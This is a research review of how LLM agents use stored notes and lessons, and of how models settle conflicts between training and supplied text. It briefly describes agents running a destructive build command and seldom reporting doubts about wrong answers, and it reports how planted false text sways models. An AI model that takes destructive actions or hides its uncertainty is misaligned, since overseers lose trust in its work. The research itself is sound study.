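This comparison needs care because ExpeL's records are also the worked examples that show the agent how to write its commands, so emptying them removes more than past experience. The records' content still matters. In the original *ExpeL* experiments, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the agent completed 59.0% of ALFWorld tasks with records of similar tasks, 42.5% with randomly chosen successful records, and 40.0% with no memory.

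The lessons also gave a smaller benefit to begin with. In those same experiments, adding lessons to the records raised success from 54.5% to 59.0% on ALFWorld and from 31% to 39% on HotpotQA. Replacing lessons with filler can remove only the benefit they gave, unless the filler itself does harm. Zhao and colleagues used 100 HotpotQA questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% with its notes intact and between 47% and 56% with altered lessons, which rules out a large effect but not a loss of five points.

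### Lessons that are vague or wrong

Zhao and colleagues suggest three reasons why agents make little use of lessons. The first is that many lessons are too general to guide a decision. ExpeL's prompt makes this very likely, because it instructs the model to write rules that are "GENERAL and HIGH LEVEL" and not to mention the attempts they came from. Following those instructions, the model might reduce a lesson about `make clean-all` to a warning to be careful with destructive commands.

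To see how lessons can do harm, Zhao and colleagues examined ReasoningBank tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. They sorted the failures into three groups: distraction, where the lesson draws the agent away from the user's request; overreliance, where the agent follows assumptions in the lesson about a page instead of looking at it; and premature inference, where the agent jumps to a conclusion and skips a check.

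| Site | Kind of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Distraction | 45.2% | 79.2% | 74.3% |
| Shopping | Overreliance | 32.3% | 8.3% | 11.4% |
| Shopping | Premature inference | 22.6% | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Content management | Distraction | 40.9% | 75.0% | 86.7% |
| Content management | Overreliance | 27.3% | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| Content management | Premature inference | 31.8% | 12.5% | 6.7% |
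| Reddit | Distraction | 26.7% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | Overreliance | 33.3% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Reddit | Premature inference | 40.0% | 28.6% | 39.1% |
| Map | Distraction | 18.8% | 74.1% | 72.7% |
| Map | Overreliance | 31.3% | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| Map | Premature inference | 50.0% | 14.8% | 18.2% |

Distraction is the main failure for the two Qwen models, while Gemini's failures are more evenly spread. These results rest on few cases, since Gemini's Map percentages, for instance, are consistent with a total of 16.

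These cases also count against the claim that agents ignore their lessons. In one, a user asks how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. The agent recalls a lesson that is bad advice for this task, which is not to open an order's details if the total is visible. It follows the lesson and reports $2,126.32. Without lessons, it opens the details of the right order and finds the correct amount, $365.42.

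A specific note can have a very large effect. In Game of 24, Suzgun and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt, 19% with the Dynamic Cheatsheet instructions and an empty cheatsheet, and 99% with a working cheatsheet. Early on, GPT-4o wrote a Python program that tries every combination, saved it to the cheatsheet, and reused it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 12% to 14% because it kept doing the arithmetic by hand. The cheatsheet is also condensed experience, so GPT-4o's improvement supports the idea that vagueness is part of the problem.

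### Attribution scores inside the model

The next proposed cause is that the model gives lessons little weight when it processes its prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured this with attribution scores, which estimate how much each part of the input influences the output. They define the score for one attention head h in layer l as

IG_{h,l} = A_{h,l}ᵀ ⊙ |∂L_θ(Y|X) / ∂A_{h,l}|

An attention head is a component that draws information from some tokens into others, and the matrix A records how strongly it does so for each pair. L is the loss, which is high when the model considers its output Y unlikely given the prompt X. The derivative measures how much the loss would change if an attention weight changed slightly, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. A connection therefore scores highly if it is strong and the output is sensitive to it. For a prompt segment s with tokens T_s, the score is

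IG_{h,l}^{(s)} = (1/|T_s|) Σ_{i∈T_s} Σ_{j∈Y} IG_{h,l}[i,j]

This adds up each token's influence on the output and averages the total over the segment. With ExpeL on ALFWorld, lessons scored low in every layer, records scored moderately, and the agent's current attempt scored highest in the later layers. The pattern held for Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters.

Zhao and colleagues call this method integrated gradients, but it differs from the standard method of that name, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the standard formula:

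IntGrad_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here f is the model's output, x is the real input and x′ is a neutral baseline. The formula integrates the output's sensitivity from the baseline to the real input, so the scores for all parts of the input add up to f(x) − f(x′), the total change in output. Zhao and colleagues' formula has no baseline and no integral, so its scores don't add up to that change. In practice, they replaced it with a simpler measure to save memory, the average size of the gradient at each token's embedding.

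The timing of the measurement matters more. Zhao and colleagues computed the scores just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had sent the agent to the right cupboard ten steps earlier, the cupboard would by then be part of the current attempt, and its influence would count toward the attempt's score instead of the lesson's. Averaging can also hide the effect of a lesson that depends on one or two words. When Zhao and colleagues emptied the lessons section, its score rose in the early and middle layers, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model has found something useful.

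### The pull of recent text

The order of text in the prompt may explain part of this pattern. ExpeL puts its lessons with the task instructions, followed by the records and then the current attempt, and the attribution scores rise in that order. A model that favoured text near the end of the prompt would produce the same ranking even if it had no particular difficulty with lessons.

Liu and colleagues described such an effect in 2023 and called it "lost in the middle". According to the summary in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), models often did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the context window, and much worse when it was in the middle.

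Researchers disagree about why models have trouble using information in the middle of a long text. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces the problem to training. Tasks that need information from far back teach models to favour the beginning of a text, and tasks that need recent information teach them to favour the end. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the design of these models makes the problem inevitable. Training can still reduce it. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), further training on long texts made Hunyuan-A13B better at retrieving facts from the middle.

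Some 2026 models still do much worse when the information they need is in the middle of a long context. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model solved only 4% of school maths problems placed in the middle of about 8,000 tokens of other text. When the problem was repeated at the end, all nine models scored within four percentage points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, four models had a measurable weakness in the middle. Repeating the problem closed the gap for two of them but left the other two 10 and 12 points short.

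But the effect of position depends on the task. *MGAL* (2026) reports the usual dip in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs, but most models did best in the middle when they had to fill in a missing sentence. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* found no consistent effect of position among up to ten instructions, and neither did a test of coding agents' instruction files, described later. Lessons resemble instructions, so these null results count against position as the main explanation. However, when *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) gave models nine positive film reviews and one negative one, the negative review had more influence if it came first or last. Position may also matter for a warning that contradicts everything around it.

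Position also can't explain why removing ReasoningBank's lessons lowered success, because something in that part of the prompt evidently had an effect. The obvious test of position is to move the lessons to just before the agent's next action without changing their wording, but none of the seven changes does this.

### Tasks the agent can do without notes

The last proposed cause is that training already covers many of the tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. They used 100 questions from each and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the right answer.

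| ExpeL's notes | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Records emptied | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Records shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Records irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Lessons emptied | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Lessons corrupted | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Lessons irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
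| Lessons replaced by filler | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

No change moved a score by more than seven points, and many scores rose. Even the records made little difference here, which suggests that the agent didn't need its notes. It is less clear that training was the reason, because in Zhao and colleagues' example of such a task, the agent can search Wikipedia and may have looked up facts it had never learned. The table also has no run without notes, which would show whether the notes helped at all.

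### What an unchanged success rate can hide

Notes can change an agent's behavior in ways that its success rate doesn't measure. Ouyang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash needed an average of 4.7 steps for the shopping tasks it completed with ReasoningBank, compared with 6.8 without memory. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that experience from harmless tasks can make an agent less safe in high-risk situations.

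Gains and losses can also cancel out. In *VibeMemBench*, the same record changed the results of both deepseek-v4-pro and kimi-k2.7-code in 118 cases. In 64 of them, one model improved and the other got worse, and the model that improved was nearly always the one that had done less well without the record. Some of this is probably chance, since each model made only four attempts per condition and an unusually bad set of attempts tends to be followed by a better one.

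Ouyang and colleagues found that ReasoningBank raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on WebArena from 40.5% to 48.8%, and Zhao and colleagues also saw success fall when they removed the lessons. Yet meaningless lessons seemed to work almost as well as real ones. Perhaps simply having a lessons section makes the agent work more carefully. The empty cheatsheet in Game of 24 had a similar effect, though it was small compared with the effect of the saved program.

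Ouyang and colleagues' other tests don't settle whether the content of the lessons matters. The model that judged whether attempts had succeeded was right only 72.7% of the time, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar results. The researchers take this as evidence that ReasoningBank tolerates errors, but one would also expect similar results if the content of the lessons mattered little. Including lessons from failures raised success on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%, a gain of about six tasks out of 187, which could easily be chance.

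In a follow-up study, the content of the lessons appeared to matter more. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*, let agents ask for lessons when they wanted them, but sometimes returned a blank instead of a lesson. With ReasoningBank, blanks lowered the scores of Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in all six comparisons, though only by 1.7 to 5.2 points. However, the agents had asked for help, and getting nothing back may itself have disrupted their work.

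### Telling an ignored lesson from a redundant one

If an agent would have used `make clean` anyway, deleting the warning about `make clean-all` changes nothing. The result looks the same as if the agent had ignored the warning. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, show how common such small effects are. They returned an agent to the exact decision in ALFWorld from which it had drawn a lesson, and compared the probabilities of its possible actions without the lesson, P, and with it, P′. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

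JS(P, P′) = ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ P′(a) log₂[P′(a)/M(a)]

The sums run over all actions a, and M is the average of P and P′. The result is 0 bits if the lesson changes nothing and 1 bit if the agent switches entirely to actions it would never have taken without it. Suppose an agent can run either `make clean-all` or `make clean`, and the lesson warns against `make clean-all`. If the warning cuts the chance of `make clean-all` from 70% to 20%, the divergence is about 0.19 bits. If it cuts the chance from 5% to 2%, the divergence is about 0.005 bits, because the agent was already likely to run `make clean`.

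Most of the 2,785 lessons that Yin and colleagues tested had a divergence near zero, and a small share had a strong effect. Some lessons made a successful action less likely or a failed one more likely. But the test covered only the first token of each action, which is roughly its verb. In the original *ExpeL* experiments, one agent stopped looking for a pan in drawers and cabinets and went straight to the stove after receiving a lesson to consider what an item is typically used for. The verb would be the same before and after the lesson, so Yin and colleagues' test could miss the change.

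Reversing a lesson would help tell more of the explanations apart than deleting it does. The table shows what the agent would do next under each explanation.

| Explanation | Lesson deleted, with its heading | Lesson reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never noticed the lesson | No change | No change |
| It noticed the lesson but overruled it | No change | Probably no change |
| It would have done the right thing anyway | No change | May follow the wrong advice |
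| Only the presence of a lessons section matters | Changes | No change |
| It uses the lesson's content | Changes | Follows the wrong advice |

Researchers would still have to read the agent's reasoning to tell whether it missed a lesson or noticed it and overruled it. A reversed lesson may also contradict what the agent learned in training, so an agent that resists it could be relying on that training. Using an arbitrary rule, such as which of two equally plausible folders to use, avoids this problem.

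*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) uses a similar design for facts. Its prompts come in pairs that differ only in whether a particular log file starts out locked. Moving the file breaks a rule if the file is locked and helps complete the task if it isn't, so always moving it or always leaving it would be wrong in one version. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 18 of 114 pairs when it was unlocked and in 4 when it was locked. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 31 of 104 pairs when it was unlocked and in 9 when it was locked. Both models used the fact, but they usually left the file alone even when moving it would have helped. The fact had a stronger effect on the action when the models reasoned first.

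The same approach can work for an agent's stored notes. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a procedure that restores an agent to a saved point and runs it with its original memory and with a neutralised version, keeping the tools, environment and random seed the same. It repeats each pair three times and compares the first action in each run. This comparison can reveal an effect that later steps would hide. For example, an agent might run `make clean-all`, break the build and then repair it in time to pass the task.

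## Laboratory conflicts between training and supplied text

The warning against `make clean-all` contradicts what a model learned in training. Researchers studied such knowledge conflicts before agents kept notes, usually by giving a model a single question and a short text that contradicted its usual answer.

When supplied text conflicts with their training, recent models usually follow the text, especially when it is plausible and the fact is obscure. They keep to their training more often when they know the fact well or have just stated their own answer. Small models writing code mostly keep to their training.

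### Asking the same question twice

The notation here comes from Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, a study of code generation. A researcher first gives the model M a question q alone and records its answer:

y_PK = M(q)

PK stands for parametric knowledge. A template T then turns the question and the answer into a context c′ that contradicts the answer, and the model gets both:

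c′ = T(q, y_PK)

y′ = M(c′, q)

The researcher classifies the new reply y′ as following training, following the context, or neither. Because c′ is built from the model's own answer, it contradicts what this model would have said. The original answer may be false, so a reply that follows training may be wrong.

Suppose the question q is to write a Python program that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order, and the model's program calls `sorted`. The template then produces a note that the latest version of Python has replaced `sorted` with `new_sorted`, which works the same way. The model then gets the note and the question together.

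| The new program calls | Classification |
|---|---|
| Only `sorted` | Follows training |
| Only `new_sorted` | Follows the context |
| Both | Neither (Bae and colleagues also count these separately) |
| Neither function, for example because it sorts the list by hand | Neither |

The last row shows how much the results depend on the scoring. A program that uses its own sorting code avoids the old function, which may be all a note was meant to achieve. In another version of the test, the note includes only the fact that a function is gone, and any program that doesn't use that function counts as following the context.

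Bae and colleagues also check whether the program works. They make every call to the old function fail, redirect calls that use the new name to the original function, and run the usual tests.

### From stubborn models to compliant ones

Early results seemed to contradict each other. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the correct name with another. Their seven models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time, according to Jeripity Venkata (2026) in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie and colleagues (2024) instead used fluent passages written to support a different answer, and models accepted these about 96% of the time.

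Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to coherence. When a researcher swaps only the name, the rest of the passage still fits the original name, so the passage contains evidence against the new one. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, and *Three Regimes* does not compare both kinds of passage on the same models.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They then replaced the one-sentence falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it. All 31 models followed the supplied text more often when it was the longer passage, by a median of 19 percentage points (range 1 to 57).

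Some of this may come from length alone. With Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of replies that followed the falsehood from 29% to 93%. But in newer model families, the same filler lowered that share by up to 39 percentage points. Only the coherent passage shifted the share in the same direction everywhere.

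### Confidence in a familiar fact

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, and split the questions into three equal groups by the subject's Wikipedia page views, a rough measure of how often the fact appeared in training. In one condition, the model got a sentence contradicting the fact and then the question. In another, the model answered the question first. The user then replied that a new source disagreed, gave the contradicting sentence and asked again.

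The table gives the share of replies that followed the contradicting sentence.

| Model | Sentence alone, obscure subjects | Sentence alone, famous subjects | After own answer, obscure subjects | After own answer, famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
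| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

For most models, fame made little difference until they had committed themselves to an answer. After that, it mattered a lot. The study fits a logistic regression to the replies in the two-turn condition:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + β log(views + 1)

Here p is the chance that the model follows the sentence. The slope β lies between −0.38 and −0.50 for the five models, so the odds that a model follows the sentence are 31% to 40% lower when the subject has about 2.7 times as many page views. Gemini's slope is the least certain, and the effect for Gemini disappears in some versions of the analysis.

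It is less clear why committing to an answer matters. When a single prompt told the models "You said" followed by their earlier answer, Claude still followed the contradicting sentence 94.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.2%. Jeripity Venkata concludes that committing only has an effect when models give the answer in their own turn. However, only the two-turn version told them that a new source disagreed, which may have made them less likely to follow it. Under either explanation, an agent that announces a full clean before opening its notes would be in much the same position as the models in the two-turn version.

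Keeping the original answer often makes sense. In the single-prompt version, Llama followed the contradicting sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. Most of the answers it kept were correct. The other four models showed no clear difference. None of the five answered more than 62% of the questions correctly without the contradicting sentence, so many of the answers they gave up were wrong anyway.

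Fouilhé and colleagues found a less consistent effect of familiarity. Of the 31 models they tested, 17 were more likely to give the memorised capital instead of the one in the supplied text when the country's name was common in ordinary text. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, showed no such effect. It may have been trained on so much text that it memorised the capitals of obscure countries just as firmly.

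Larger models also relied on their training more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between model size and the share of memorised answers across six kinds of fact. Part of the reason is that small models have memorised fewer facts. The smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, even when no supplied text contradicted their training.

How often a fact changes may also affect whether supplied text overrides what a model learned in training. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a lecture on her group's research, reports that supplied text was less able to override facts that change regularly than facts that never change. This is unhelpful, since text is most useful for updating facts that have changed. *Three Regimes* found no such effect when it measured change by the number of edits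 to a subject's Wikidata entry, but its questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who wrote a book.

### Plausibility and wording

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied how believable the contradicting text was. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way under several phrasings and for which it rejected the alternative answer. For a model that answers that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction is that the pull of Mars made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

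When GPT-5.2, a recent model, was told to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% if the passage matched that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage was implausible, and 33.7% if the passage was a plausible contradiction. The plausible contradiction therefore changed more than half of the model's answers. A typical lesson in an agent's notes is also plausible, which should help the agent accept it.

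Repetition strongly influences whether a model follows supplied text. In *Memory vs. Context?*, giving the false sentence twice instead of once raised the share of replies that followed it to between 85% and 97% for every size of Pythia. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that when the task was to rely on a passage, repeating it worked about as well as adding an explanation of why the model's belief was wrong.

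The wording of the question matters even more. After "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", Qwen3-14B almost never gave the memorised capital, but it gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Fouilhé and colleagues gave the models raw text to continue and allowed only ten tokens, so a chat assistant with room to reason may be less sensitive to wording. Still, a result from a single template is weak evidence of how often a model favours its training over supplied text in general.

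Warnings pose a particular problem because they usually mention the thing to avoid. According to Sun, Bai and Dredze, Kortukov and colleagues (2024) found that models kept a wrong answer more often if it appeared anywhere in the supplied text, even as a distraction. Small models can also miss a negation. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed "is London" to "is not London", Pythia-160M chose London almost as often as before, while Pythia-12B chose it 42 percentage points less often. A note such as "never run `make clean-all`" shows the agent the wrong command just as it is choosing one. Current models understand negation far better than Pythia does, but the experiments don't show whether naming the wrong command still makes them more likely to run it.

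### What the task asks for

The instruction had the largest effect in *Three Regimes*. Jeripity Venkata gave the models 100 of the questions with their contradicting sentences and told them either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

| Model | Follows the document when told to use only the document | Follows the document when told to use its own knowledge |
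|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% |

Gemini could keep its own answer but did so only when told to. It followed the contradicting sentence in almost every other condition.

*Task Matters* reports more mixed results. Contradictions hardly affected tasks in which the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. But when GPT-5.2 had to answer questions using only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with ones that agreed with what it already knew. The result probably differs from the 100% in the table because Jeripity Venkata's documents were single sentences that mostly contained a believable wrong name, whereas some passages in *Task Matters* were absurd. An instruction to trust the text seems to work best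 when the text is plausible.

The same weakness affects models that grade other models' answers. In one case from Sun, Bai and Dredze, a passage recommended home treatments for toothache, including motor oil. The question was whether one can treat a toothache at home. The expected answer was yes, and the reply agreed, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. A model used to judge whether an agent followed its notes could make the same mistake when a note is odd but correct.

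### When the answer is a program

The code-generation study comes closest to a coding agent's situation, and its models followed the supplied text least. Bae and colleagues tested three small Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on short Python problems. They told each model that Python had removed or renamed a function the model had used, or had removed an operator such as the plus sign.

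| Notice | The new program | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | Still uses it | 94.9% | 84.4% | 82.6% |
| Operator removed | Still uses it | 94.7% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| Function renamed | Uses only the old name | 83.3% | 75.8% | 52.2% |
| Function renamed | Uses only the new name | 1.9% | 9.4% | 25.7% |
| Function renamed | Uses both names | 3.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Function renamed | Uses neither name | 10.9% | 11.1% | 8.3% |

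Larger models followed the notices about code more often, but they followed false text less often when answering questions. On questions about world capitals, the share of replies that followed the false text fell from 47.7% for the smallest model to 0.5% for the largest. On questions about Olympic winners, which the models knew less well, it fell from 100% to 76.7%. This may be because a strong memory is the main obstacle to following the text in a one-word answer, while in a program the model must also keep applying the rule as it writes, which larger models do better.

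Some programs followed the notice but still failed the tests. When the 8B model was told only that a function had been removed, 17.4% of its programs avoided the function, and 14.1% both avoided it and passed. When the notice also named a replacement, 25.7% of the programs used the new function correctly in place of the old one, but the share that did so and passed was still 14.1%.

These models are far weaker than those in current coding agents, so the percentages are a poor guide to what Claude Code or Codex would do. Some of the notices were also hard to believe, such as the claim that Python had dropped the plus sign, which a programmer would probably ignore.

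### Heads that favour memory or context

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that settle these conflicts. Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, identified attention heads that mainly retrieve what the model learned in training and others that mainly draw on the supplied text. As Sun, Bai and Dredze describe it, their method switches off or alters selected heads to push the model towards one source. If each head always kept the same role, a developer could make an agent heed its notes by weakening the heads that retrieve what it learned in training.

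An attention head's role doesn't appear to be fixed. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li and colleagues (2025) found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Fouilhé and colleagues report that Li's team also found that the effects of altering several heads don't simply add up. A head that favours trained knowledge on one set of prompts may favour the supplied text on another, so a repair tuned on questions about capital cities could make an agent rely less on its notes about a software build.

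The timing of the decision is more consistent. Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the model's intermediate state after each layer into scores for the next token, as though that layer were the last. In every model family, the scores for the memorised answer and the supplied answer diverged clearly only in the second half of the network.

Bae and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal state whether the model was using its training or the supplied text. The classifier was highly accurate in later layers when they trained and tested it on the same kind of task. When they trained it on questions and tested it on code, it was no better than guessing at most layers, although it reached 80.65% accuracy at one layer of the 8B model. When they shifted the 8B model's internal state in the direction the classifier had learned from questions, the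 model switched sources in only 12.6% of the coding cases where they tried it.

### Entropy neurons

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, studied a smaller component, the entropy neuron. A neuron in the last layer adds a vector w_i to the model's internal state, and a final matrix converts that state into a score for every possible next token. The matrix almost ignores some directions of the state. Entropy neurons write mostly in those directions, so they barely change which tokens rank highest, but they do change the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among the tokens.

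For each neuron, the share of its output that falls in the ignored directions is

ρ_i = ‖V₀ᵀ w_i‖ / ‖w_i‖

where V₀ contains the ignored directions and the bars denote length. A value near 1 means that almost all of the neuron's output falls there. Tighidet and colleagues selected neurons with a high ρ and little direct effect on the token scores.

The researchers gave Phi-1.5, a small model, prompts that state a false sentence and then repeat it without the end, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They switched off 12 entropy neurons by holding each neuron's activity at its average value, and did the same for 100 random sets of 12 other neurons. Afterwards, the model sometimes copied the false text where it had previously relied on its training. For example, it changed its answer for the maker of Mac OS X Panther from Apple to Google.

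Such cases were rare. Of the answers that came from training, 0.4% switched to the text, compared with 0.2% for the random sets. Of the answers that matched neither source, 2.5% switched to the text, compared with 0.3% for the random sets. Entropy neurons seem to restrain copying in this model, but they account for very little of the resistance to supplied text. In two of the other models, Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, their overall effect was not clearly larger than random neurons could produce.

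### Context-aware decoding

A different approach leaves the model's components alone and adjusts its output. Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed context-aware decoding in *Trusting Your Evidence*. At every step, the model scores the possible next tokens twice, once with the supplied text c and once without it. The method then exaggerates the difference:

y_t ~ softmax[(1 + α) z(y_t | c, q, y_<t) − α z(y_t | q, y_<t)]

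Here z is the model's score for a token, q is the question, y_<t is what the model has written so far, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The number α sets the strength, and 0 gives ordinary decoding. In terms of probabilities, the method weights each token by

p(y_t | c, q, y_<t)^(1+α) / p(y_t | q, y_<t)^α

so a token gains if the text made it more likely.

In the renamed-function example, suppose each name is a single token. The model gives `new_sorted` a 1% chance without the note and 40% with it, and `sorted` has the rest in both cases. Even with the note, ordinary decoding would pick the old name more often than not. With α = 0.5, the weight of `new_sorted` is 0.4^1.5 / 0.01^0.5 ≈ 2.53, and that of `sorted` is 0.6^1.5 / 0.99^0.5 ≈ 0.47. These weights raise the chance of the new name from 40% to about 84%.

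The formula works the same way for a false note, so it helps only when the supplied text should override the model's training. It also needs the model's token scores and roughly twice the computation. After a few steps, an agent's own plans and commands may already reflect the note, and deleting the note from the second run would not remove those traces.

Augenstein reports that her group compared many techniques for making models use supplied text, from prompting to changes inside the network, and found that none was clearly best.

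### Planted falsehoods and true notes

Most of these experiments supply false text, so a model that keeps its own answer is often right. When GPT-5.5 rejects the wrong director for a famous film, it does what most users would want. But an agent that ignores a correct warning about its own project makes a mistake, even though both responses would count as following training.

True notes also differ from planted falsehoods in the kind of knowledge they contradict. A falsehood may contradict a fact the model has read thousands of times, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. A warning against running `make clean-all` in one company's project contradicts only a general habit, since the model has never read that the command is safe there. This should make true notes easier to accept, but the code-generation results are evidence against it, because the models mostly kept to their habits.

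Artificial tests also exaggerate how often models reject supplied text. Augenstein's group compared these tests with real documents retrieved to check real claims. They found that the real documents rarely conflicted with the models' knowledge, and that models rejected them less often than the artificial text.

Agents can also be too ready to follow what they are given. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 71 tasks in which a simulated user's request rested on a false belief. In one task, the user believed that sushi originated in Korea and asked for the import tariff based on its country of origin. The agent's instructions required it to correct false premises before using any tools, but most agents calculated the tariff for Korea. Success rates ranged from 7% for a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash to 68% for MiniMax-M3, with GPT-5.1 at 41%. Agents had to point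 out the error explicitly to succeed, so the scores may slightly understate how often they recognised it.

### Conflicts over a long run

In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that has noticed a contradiction still takes it into account many steps later, which a single question can't show. They used four agent harnesses, including Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenHands running GPT-5. They chose research tasks on which the model, asked without tools, was confident in a wrong answer. The agents could then search the web and run code.

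When agents finished with a wrong answer, mentions of the correct one were concentrated in the first tenth of the run. This does not prove that they had good evidence and dropped it, because the correct answer may have been only one of many candidates mentioned.

The agents also seldom told the user about doubts. On the MoNaCo benchmark, GPT-5 acknowledged uncertainty in 1.6% of its wrong final answers and Claude Code in 13.9%. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and report unresolved conflicts. Both rates rose to about 61%, but GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

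The contradictions in this study came from search results and the agents' own reasoning, not from saved notes. But an agent reads its notes at the start of a session too, and often acts on them much later.

### Whether models trust their own text

Unlike most laboratory texts, an agent's notes are written by the model itself. Models might discount text they wrote or give it extra weight.

In the closest test, *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, each model answered the question, and if it was right, it received its own argument for a wrong option. Half the time the argument was anonymous. Otherwise, the model was also told that it had written the argument in an earlier session when asked the same question.

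| Model | Gives up its right answer, anonymous argument | Gives up its right answer, argument labelled as its own |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |

The label made all seven models more likely to change their answers, by 7.1 points on average. However, the study didn't include arguments labelled as another model's work, so some of the increase may come from naming any source. The models also answered without step-by-step reasoning.

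*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that, in moral judgments, models adopted a position more often when the prompt attributed it to them than when it attributed the same position to another AI. The gap was 31 to 74 points in older models and 5 to 27 points in five newer ones, with GPT-5.4 the lowest. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a model rated answers labelled as its own only about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, and it corrected every wrong answer whatever the label.

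Labeling text as a note may make models rely on it less. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), small models relied more on an outdated note when it lacked the heading that identified it as a note. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that agents respond to how confidently a remembered claim is worded and are little affected by its source.

Models may also react to the text itself, apart from how it is labeled. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models predict what comes next with more certainty after text they wrote than after text by another model, but that doesn't mean they can recognize the text as their own. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether models can do this, and some apparent successes reflect a tendency to say they wrote any text that seems good.

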